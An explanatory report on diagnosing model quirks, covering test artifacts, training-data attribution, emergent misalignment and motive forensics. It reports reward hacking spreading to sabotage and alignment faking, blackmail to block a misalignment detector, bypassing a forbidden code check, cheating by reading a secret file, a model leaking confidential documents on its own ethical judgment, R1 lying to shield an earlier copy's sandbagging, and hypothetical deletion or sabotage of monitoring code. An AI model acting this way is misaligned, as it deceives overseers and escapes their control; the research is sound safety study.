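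Sometimes the error is in the scoring rule. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's filters blocked many biology and cybersecurity prompts from reaching the model. Depending on the set-up, the user got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on graduate-level science questions when it accepted the substitute answers, and at 56% when it counted refusals as wrong. Neither score measured Fable 5 alone. Claude Code recorded the switch between models only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read just the answers could have blamed Fable 5 for a quirk of Opus 4.8.

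### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness can hide a behaviour or create one. Gemini models, for example, took a bad action in a test because it seemed to be the expected response. A high rate in such a test may overstate the rate in ordinary use, but the tendency to behave differently under test is still a real property of the model.

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a way to find out which parts of a test let a model recognise it. AISI built a simulation of an AI company in which a model worked as a programming assistant, then summarised real tasks its staff had given to Claude Code and ran them in the simulation. Models could not reliably tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, so the simulated setting provided few clues. But they could distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work, which meant that the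 tasks themselves were recognisable. None of the three Claude models sabotaged safety research in these tests, but they may have recognised that they were being tested.

The same comparison works for a quirk. A developer can run ordinary tasks in the suspicious test environment and the task that produced the quirk in a realistic one. If only the test environment produces the quirk, the developer should look for clues or faults in it before drawing conclusions about the model.

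### How much a clean result rules out

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without an occurrence, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 occurrences a day in a product with ten million daily conversations. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million conversations, a developer needs about three million trials without an occurrence.

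The limit rises if the grader misses cases, from 3/n to 6/n if it catches only half of them. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use. If a fault appears only after an hour's pause, the developer won't find it with short conversations, however many they run.

A single confirmed occurrence leaves the rate very uncertain. If a behaviour appeared once in a million conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000.

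### What each sign is worth

Physicists have learned to look for certain signs when they have to decide whether an effect is real. All of them apply to models, though some are worth much more than others:

| Sign | Case from physics | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The result grows more significant with more data | The pentaquark of 2003 disappeared instead | Strong against chance, but none against a faulty test |
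| An independent instrument detects the effect | Arecibo recorded a radio burst after Parkes had | Strongest evidence that the effect is real |
| The effect responds smoothly to a suspected cause | Rayleigh's gap grew fivefold when all his nitrogen came from ammonia | Strong for that cause, which may be a bug |
| The effect coincides with a change in the apparatus | Perytons appeared when someone opened a microwave oven | Weak if changes are frequent, strong if the effect returns each time |
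| The effect stays at the edge of detection | N-rays, described below | Strong for an artifact, but only after much more data |

If an effect is real and constant in size, its significance in sigma grows with the square root of the number of trials, so quadrupling the trials should raise a 3-sigma result to 6 sigma. If the result is still at 3 sigma, the apparent effect has halved.

An independent instrument for testing a model might use different chips, a harness written by another team, and human graders instead of an automated one. Two tests that use the same grader are not independent checks for that grader's errors.

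In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check to some code, but existing errors blocked its work. In 13% of runs, it disobeyed its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which is good evidence that the amount of work affected the behaviour. But a server bug can vary just as smoothly with the number of users, so a smooth response like this identifies a cause without showing whether the quirk lies in the model.

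When a quirk begins soon after a change to the apparatus, the timing is stronger evidence that the change caused it if such changes are rare. If engineers update the serving software three times a day at random moments, about 63% of unrelated quirks will begin within eight hours after an update, so this timing gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6 in favour of the update being the cause. With one update a month, about 1% would do so, and the ratio could reach 90. In either case, reversing the update and then restoring it is a much better test.

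In a 1953 lecture, later transcribed as Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*, the chemist Irving Langmuir described what he called "the science of things that aren't so". Berkeley Lab's *Pathological Science* summarises his warning signs. A claimed effect stays barely detectable, and strengthening its supposed cause does not make it larger, yet its supporters claim great accuracy. They propose fantastic theories and answer criticism with improvised excuses. Support rises to about half of the field, then fades away.

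His textbook case was N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Observers judged its presence by slight changes in a faint glow. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers kept reporting the same results.

When testers feel that a model is "slightly off", a developer can check their impression by showing them unlabeled pairs of answers from the old and new models and asking which came from the new one. Testers who guessed would get 50 out of 100 pairs right on average, with a sigma of 5, so 65 right answers would be a 3-sigma result. If they do no better than chance, the difference may still appear only in longer conversations, so the developer should test those too before dismissing the complaint.

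### When the quirk will not come back

When investigators can't reproduce a quirk, they often haven't recreated the right conditions. Zhipu AI's engineers could not reproduce the garbled text in their ordinary test set-up. They succeeded only after imitating the live service and increasing the load, and even then it appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once required between 6,000 and 10,000 requests under the right load. A hundred clean repeats on an idle server would have been almost no evidence that the quirk was absent.

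A developer in this position can calculate what its clean repeats rule out, then match the original conditions more closely by using the same hardware, the same load, and a session of the same length and age. It can also improve its recording and wait for the quirk to recur, as the astronomers at Parkes did with the perytons. OpenAI's improved feedback command served the same purpose. If the developer suspects a particular component, it can replace that component without waiting for proof. Anthropic reversed the compiler-related change for Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the bug in that model, because the same change had demonstrably harmed Haiku 3.5.

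Failing to reproduce a quirk doesn't rule it out. If it occurs once in 100,000 requests, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 repeats won't show it. If it was an artifact of a bug that somebody has since fixed, none of the repeats will show it. The likelihood ratio is almost 1, so the failed repeats hardly change the odds between the two explanations. A complete transcript remains good evidence that the behaviour happened once, even if nobody can make it happen again.

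Codex shows the risk of closing such a case too early. OpenAI's investigation ended in October 2025 without finding a single large fault. In January 2026, a user named Fitch reported in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security measure that ran before the main program started had been causing a fault since version 0.43, released on 1 October. OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onwards without finding it. Fitch supplied a way to reproduce the fault, and a fix followed the next day.

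## Finding the cause in training and how far it has spread

Once a developer has ruled out faulty tests and infrastructure bugs, it can look for what in training caused the quirk. The developer can then use that cause to decide where to look for further damage.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The goblin investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming.

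With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and the team looked at which conversations contained them. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT (0.667/0.025 divided by 0.333/0.975). If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

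The Nerdy prompt explained some of the playfulness, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected the training for that personality. Staff used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't, and checked how the reward signals had scored each group. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas about half would be expected if mentioning creatures had no effect on the score.

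A third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt. The team therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower.

OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own outputs made this worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. Some of these outputs then became examples for later supervised training, which made the habit stronger. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and also an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

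In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Goblin mentions rose again in that model, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to suppress them in Codex with a system prompt.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins is good but circumstantial. Anything else in the same training run that favoured creatures could also have raised both rates. A direct test would train two copies of the model, one with the reward and one without, but OpenAI did not report such a test. Because it removed the reward and filtered the examples at the same time, a later fall in goblins would not show which change was responsible. This evidence is enough for a habit of vocabulary, but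 for a serious fault, a developer should run the direct test before treating the cause as found.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found a similar loop in a controlled experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained open models on example solutions written by another model. The models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer that filters training examples for a known fault therefore has to catch nearly all the faulty ones.

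### Why some habits stay where the model learned them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated why some trained habits spread beyond the prompt used in training and others don't. They fine-tuned two small open models, which means training them further on a limited set of examples. The examples taught one of four behaviours, including goblin mentions and flattery, under one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all. For each, they calculated:

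narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Before the fine-tuning, they had also measured how far each system prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its usual state. Habits learned under a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely, while those learned under a prompt that caused a larger shift tended not to. The correlation between the size of the shift and the narrowness of the habit was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, which leaves about half the variation unexplained in the first and about two thirds in the second.

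An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supported the same idea. They first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt much as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it flattery under the playful prompt, the narrowness was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the earlier training.

On this account, the Nerdy prompt was distinctive enough that the model should have mentioned goblins mostly when given that prompt. Reusing the outputs as general training examples may explain why the habit spread, though nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models.

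The study also shows that a system prompt can fail to remove a strong habit. The original model accepted none of the harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' test. After they trained it to accept all of them, it still accepted 26% when given a system prompt with instructions to refuse such requests.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Developers usually save checkpoints during training, so they can ask the model the same questions before and after each stage. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a fault found this way in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the checkpoints. After supervised training, the model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it often complied if the request also set a condition such as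 a 50-word limit. Both checkpoints refused when the request had no word limit.

A comparison like this shows when a behaviour appeared, but only if someone tests for it. It can also point to the wrong stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then gave them identical fine-tuning on how to behave. The models showed different values after the fine-tuning, but the earlier documents had caused the difference.

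Rare behaviours are hard to find by asking questions, because most answers will be normal. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating whatever a training stage changed. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. The method runs the earlier and later checkpoints side by side and chooses each token from adjusted scores:

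amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

Suppose training raised the logit of every token in a harmful ten-token reply by 2. With α = 0.3, each logit rises by another 0.6, which makes each token about 1.8 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits training didn't change. Over ten tokens, this compounds to a factor of about 400.

Goodfire tried this on a small Llama model that it had trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised that to once in 30. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

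The method can also give an early warning. In another test, a small OLMo model complied with a certain harmful request once in 100 attempts after reinforcement learning. When 5% of that training was complete, the model refused the request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25.

Developers can't use amplified rates to estimate how often users will see a behaviour, because the method inflates those rates by design. Setting α too high makes the text incoherent, and a value that suits one pair of checkpoints may not suit another. Developers also have to choose the prompts, and short chats about marriage won't reveal a fault that appears only in long programming sessions.

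Other methods look inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The researchers fed 10,000 random texts to a model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and translated the result into related words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the texts were unrelated to finance. An AI investigator given such clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details.

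These traces may be much fainter in a commercial model, because its post-training covers thousands of subjects. They were so clear here because all the training examples were about the same subject, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the traces.

### Finding the examples responsible

Data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a behaviour. Goodfire did this for OLMo 2's fault by representing both the behaviour and the examples as directions in the model's activations. For the behaviour, it took 150 harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, and averaged the difference between the activations for the new answers and those for the old refusals. For each training example, it took the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. It then compared the two directions:

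score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

Here b is the direction of the behaviour and d is the direction of the example. A score near 1 means the example pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away from it. In the top-ranked examples, the user had asked for something crude or explicit, often with detailed instructions on style. The preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

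A high score is only a suspicion, so Goodfire changed the data and repeated the training stage:

| Change to the 378,000 examples | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 with the highest scores | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove everything written by four of the 20 models that had generated the data | 84% |

Ranking the examples cost about $30 in computing time. An AI judge that looked for toxic answers cost $500 and worked less well at this scale, although it did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of examples.

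A third method cost about $320 and uses gradients, the adjustments an example makes to the weights during training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies the same idea to broader misbehaviour by testing whether suspected examples and harmful outputs would push the weights in similar directions.

All of these methods need access to the training data, and they can only trace a behaviour that is already known. Even after Goodfire removed the highest-scoring examples, more than a third of the harmful answers remained. Attribution also works badly when the cause is something missing from training.

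In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests. They considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether training for other abilities had, or whether the safety training had a gap. They concluded that the cause was mainly a gap, since nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Continued reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which suggests that this training wasn't the cause. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced it, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The team responded by adding training material, because there were no particular bad examples to delete.

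### Small lessons with broad effects

The main reason to worry about a trivial quirk is that training on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior far outside that subject. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, because choosing questions that show an effect exaggerates it.

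When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, so it must have depended on what the examples implied about whoever wrote them. One explanation is that the model infers from the examples what kind of character it is supposed to be, then acts in that character everywhere. Another is that the adjustments that teach the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open because researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data.

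The training examples can look harmless. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse or dangerous advice, scored ten replies to each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1, and counted only the most harmful. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 for models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. These scores measure how bad the models could get, not how they usually answered.

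The kind of damage also varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice leads them to give directly harmful recommendations. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a case in which training on outdated bird names changed the identity a model adopted. A developer therefore can't tell from the subject of the training examples where the damage will appear. For this reason, the goblin quirk was also worth checking for other effects, although OpenAI reported nothing worse than more mentions of creatures.

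### Cheating that spreads

All of those experiments involved deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model could also become misaligned by learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. They trained models on programming tasks with exploitable scoring. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned reward hacking, and they also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to accept their training.

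Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

The researchers then measured misbehaviour in settings unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Misalignment clearly increased in models that had learned to cheat, starting at about the same point in training as the cheating. There was no such increase in models that went through the same training without learning to cheat.

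Another group of models was trained with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable. These models also cheated, but they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. As with the security course, the effect on other behaviour depended on how the training presented the behaviour being learned. How often a model cheats therefore doesn't show whether the cheating has led to worse behaviour.

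Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in debate, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change the model.

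However, other researchers have trained open models that cheated reliably but showed little or no wider misbehaviour. In one replication that Jose and Stastny cite, telling the model that cheating was acceptable had no measurable benefit. A developer that finds reward hacking has good reason to test for wider damage, but can't assume it exists.

### How much carries over to real models

Researchers often produce emergent misalignment by training a model only on bad examples, which no developer would do by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models from ordinary post-training. Goodfire's medical model, trained on data with only 5% bad advice, is closer to a real accident, and it gave harmful answers very rarely.

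But diluting the harmful data can also hide the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked the model to answer in the form of Python code, 22% of its answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

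Retraining can hide a quirk without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code. Passing tests after retraining is therefore much more convincing if the tests include prompts that resemble the training examples suspected of causing the quirk.

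Training intended to make a model behave well often generalises poorly too. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to their blackmail test, in which the assistant always behaved properly. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the assistant's values, but a separate automated audit found no matching improvement in the model's other behaviour. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore lower the rate of misbehaviour on that test without fixing the underlying fault.

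Some training carried over to situations unlike the training examples. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas improved results on the blackmail test as much as 28 times as much training on scenarios similar to the test. It also improved the audit results. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that these kinds of improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning.

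But that training did not reward the opposite behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, a set of principles that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy that had never been taught the principles. By the end, the two gave harmful answers at about the same rate. Good character training may slow the effect of a faulty reward, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent that effect.

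### Contained or spreading

To judge how far a quirk has spread, a developer can look for these differences:

| What to compare | Contained quirk | Spreading quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Rate inside and outside the situation where training encouraged it | Rises only inside | Rises in both |
| Successive versions of the model | Stops rising once the cause is gone | Returns in the next version |
| Unrelated safety tests, before and after the training stage | No change | Worse results |
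| The same safety tests, with details borrowed from the suspected examples | No change | Worse results |
| Two copies of the model, trained with and without the suspected cause | Differ only in the quirk | Differ in other ways too |

The last comparison is the most expensive, but it is also the most informative because it can reveal side effects of the cause that nobody had connected with the quirk. A developer can reduce the cost by repeating only the training stage in which the quirk appeared, as Goodfire did, or by amplifying the difference between the two copies.

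Measuring a quirk at only one point in time can hide how far it is spreading. Goblins appeared 78 times as often with the Nerdy personality as elsewhere, so they looked specific to that personality, and only the training records showed that they were increasing everywhere. A developer that doesn't track a behaviour during training can still measure it afterwards in the saved checkpoints.

Asking a model about itself is easy, but its answers are unreliable after a repair. In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, models that had become harmful also rated themselves as more harmful, with a correlation of 0.79 between self-rated and measured harmfulness across 15 models. But after the researchers retrained the trivia models on correct answers, the models' self-ratings fell to 0.14 while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43.

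A quirk can be serious even if it hasn't spread, just as the goblins spread but were apparently harmless. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-20b that had not learned the principles, and its rate of harmful answers to requests disguised as maths rose from 8% to 82%. The model still refused almost all requests of the same kinds when they were not disguised. The fault was well contained, but anyone who discovered the disguise could exploit it.

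## Telling a mistake from a harmful aim

Tracing a quirk to its cause in training does not always explain why a model took a particular harmful action. Suppose an AI agent deletes the code that its developer uses to monitor it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the agent may only have been trying to make the program faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. But if the agent deleted the code to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

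An action is a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent. This definition depends on what the model knew, not on how bad its aim was, so a model that knowingly disobeys a user to protect somebody else is misaligned. A model that wipes a database because it misread a file name has made a mistake.

Developers face a similar question when the user's own request is harmful. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors about a payment to himself. The model never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it spotted the problem and refused. This shows that it could recognise the fraud, but not that it did so in the first run.

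### Forming explanations and testing them

The standard protocol for model forensics comes from a 2026 paper first titled *Model Incrimination*. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and list possible explanations for its behavior. The chain of thought may not reflect the real causes, so they use it only as a source of ideas. They then change the prompt or the situation and check which explanation correctly predicts what the model does.

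*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that made a coding error, apparently because the names of two parameters were misleading. If the names caused the error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each odd behaviour it finds.

They also found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may be more useful for elaborate ones. But developers use such tools to support statements like "the model believed that its action was legitimate". Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would not have acted without the belief, and the best way to find out is to change the belief and check whether the model still acts the same way.

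Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, the protocol relies on agreement between independent experiments. Three AI judges that read the same misleading chain of thought may provide little more evidence than one, because their judgments aren't independent.

An experiment that changes the prompt may also alter something else, or remove only part of the suspected cause. Even if it removes the whole cause, another may produce the same behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore advises giving much more weight to a specific prediction that comes true than to one that fails, since a failure often means the experiment was badly designed.

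### Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcut

The investigators applied this protocol to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed a code check, which was forbidden, instead of fixing the type errors that blocked its work. A type error occurs when a program uses one kind of data as if it were another.

The model's chain of thought often described fixing the errors as a lot of work. It also included arguments that the model's approach was more proper than the user's. This suggested that either the model was avoiding the work, or it had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone.

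The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation as if another model were doing the work, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

The investigators then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would reveal it. A model trying to hide the shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not.

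These results are good evidence of reluctance, because reluctance here means only that the model avoids a task more often when the task takes more work. The investigators could vary the amount of work and see the effect, but they had no direct test of what the model knew. Its third-person answers show that it could recognise the right course of action, but not that it did so while working.

*Why did my model do that* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. According to a reader's comment on the study, the model called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when it judged the same run as an outsider.

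The missing cover-up is also weak evidence that the model did not know it was disobeying. It may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or known but been unwilling to hide it. Suppose a model that knew would try to hide the shortcut 60% of the time, and one that didn't know never would. Finding no cover-up would then multiply the odds of misalignment by 0.4. If these problems with the test reduced the 60% to 10%, it would multiply the odds by 0.9, which barely changes them.

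The investigators concluded that the laziness was real, that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and that they could easily be wrong. A developer can still act on the first finding. If the model takes more shortcuts when it has more work, the developer should test it on larger tasks than the one that revealed the problem and make the check harder to avoid.

### A warning to investors

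A model can also have several motives at once. Singh and colleagues asked another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to make an email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's documents included an internal review showing that its main customer used its product to surveil ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email.

| Change to the situation | Runs with a warning |
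|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with something unobjectionable | 0% |
| Remove the ethical content, so that the product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about working without much human supervision | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add a legal assessment | 56% |
| Remove several of the main factors together | About 3% |

Ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single motive, but they explain only part of the behaviour. The effects also depended on each other. Moving the customer from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate only from 65% to 59% by itself, but from 19% to 3% once the investigators had removed several other reasons for a warning. If they had tested the country only on its own, they would have concluded that it didn't matter.

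How often the model gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. A model whose aim was simply to expose the surveillance would have warned the reporter and the regulator more often. Kimi K2.5 mostly warned people who were about to make a financial decision.

Its own explanations were less consistent. When it had to justify its changes to the email, its answers mentioned investor protection in 100% of cases, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had almost three times the effect of removing the risk to investors. When the investigators made it rank its motives, human rights came first. A reviewer who asked only one of these questions could have reached a different conclusion.

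This does not make the warnings a mistake. In some runs, the model noted that the user wanted a compelling pitch and decided that leaving out the surveillance would be unethical. A reviewer may approve of that decision, but a business that gives the model confidential documents still needs to know that the model may disclose them.

### A lie for the sake of consistency

In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took an easy maths test and found a note apparently left by an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the earlier copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. The investigators then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and counted "no" as deception.

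R1 might have answered "no" because it interpreted the question as not covering the note. To check this, the investigators changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then gave a false answer in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently interpreted the question as covering the note.

In its chain of thought, R1 often argued that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should therefore stand by that copy's decision. If this argument affected its behavior, R1 should deceive less often when someone else had tampered with the test. According to a reader's comment on Singh and colleagues' study, R1 deceived 46.9% of the time with the earlier copy and 7.4% with a whistleblowing developer. R1 might have trusted the developer's note less, but it expressed doubts at similar rates whether the note came from the earlier copy (12.2%) or the developer (16.6%).

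Whenever R1's reasoning included a sentence about who had tampered with the test, the investigators made R1 rewrite it, and the deception became less common. Deception also fell sharply when they removed a line from the earlier copy expressing hope that R1 would understand. R1's drive to be consistent therefore depended partly on the earlier copy's invitation.

This motive is less alarming than a plan to escape control, but R1 still gave a false answer to a direct question. The explanation also suggests that the problem might recur in agents on long projects, which often read notes from their own earlier sessions. A developer could test whether a model will conceal a fault when such a note contains an instruction to overlook it.

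### Why motives are hard to establish

All three cases show that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and that investigators can test only the explanations they have thought of. They get most of their ideas for explanations from the chain of thought. If future models reason in a form people cannot read, investigators will need another source of ideas, even if automated monitors can still answer yes-or-no questions about what a model is doing.

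A capable model with a harmful aim could choose actions that look like mistakes. If it put a bug in monitoring code, for example, an investigator might be unable to tell it from an ordinary bug. The pattern across many bugs could be more revealing. Suppose accidental bugs in this code are equally likely to weaken monitoring or make it stricter. If 18 out of 20 bugs weakened it, the probability of at least that many by chance would be about one in 5,000. This would still not prove intent, since an innocent programming habit could have the same effect.

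A model may also have more than one motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the possibility that one part of a model drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. In the number-guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs, but Singh and colleagues found that the runs fell into two distinct groups. The model cheated about 80% of the time in one group and hardly ever in the other. The first few paragraphs of reasoning, written before the model made any guesses, largely determined which group a run fell into.

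The question of whether Kimi K2 Thinking "wants" to cheat may therefore have no single answer. The investigators try to avoid this problem by using "motive" to mean any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. This is often enough for a release decision, because a developer mainly needs to know when the behaviour will occur and what will stop it. The developer can predict both from such a factor, whether or not it resembles a human motive.

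### Whether confusion is too easy an explanation

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on misalignment reads too much into models' behaviour. They blame vague concepts, unreliable datasets and a lack of experiments that test causes, and they want stronger evidence before such research influences deployment decisions. People replying to the work on model forensics raised the opposite concern, that investigators too readily accept that a model was merely confused.

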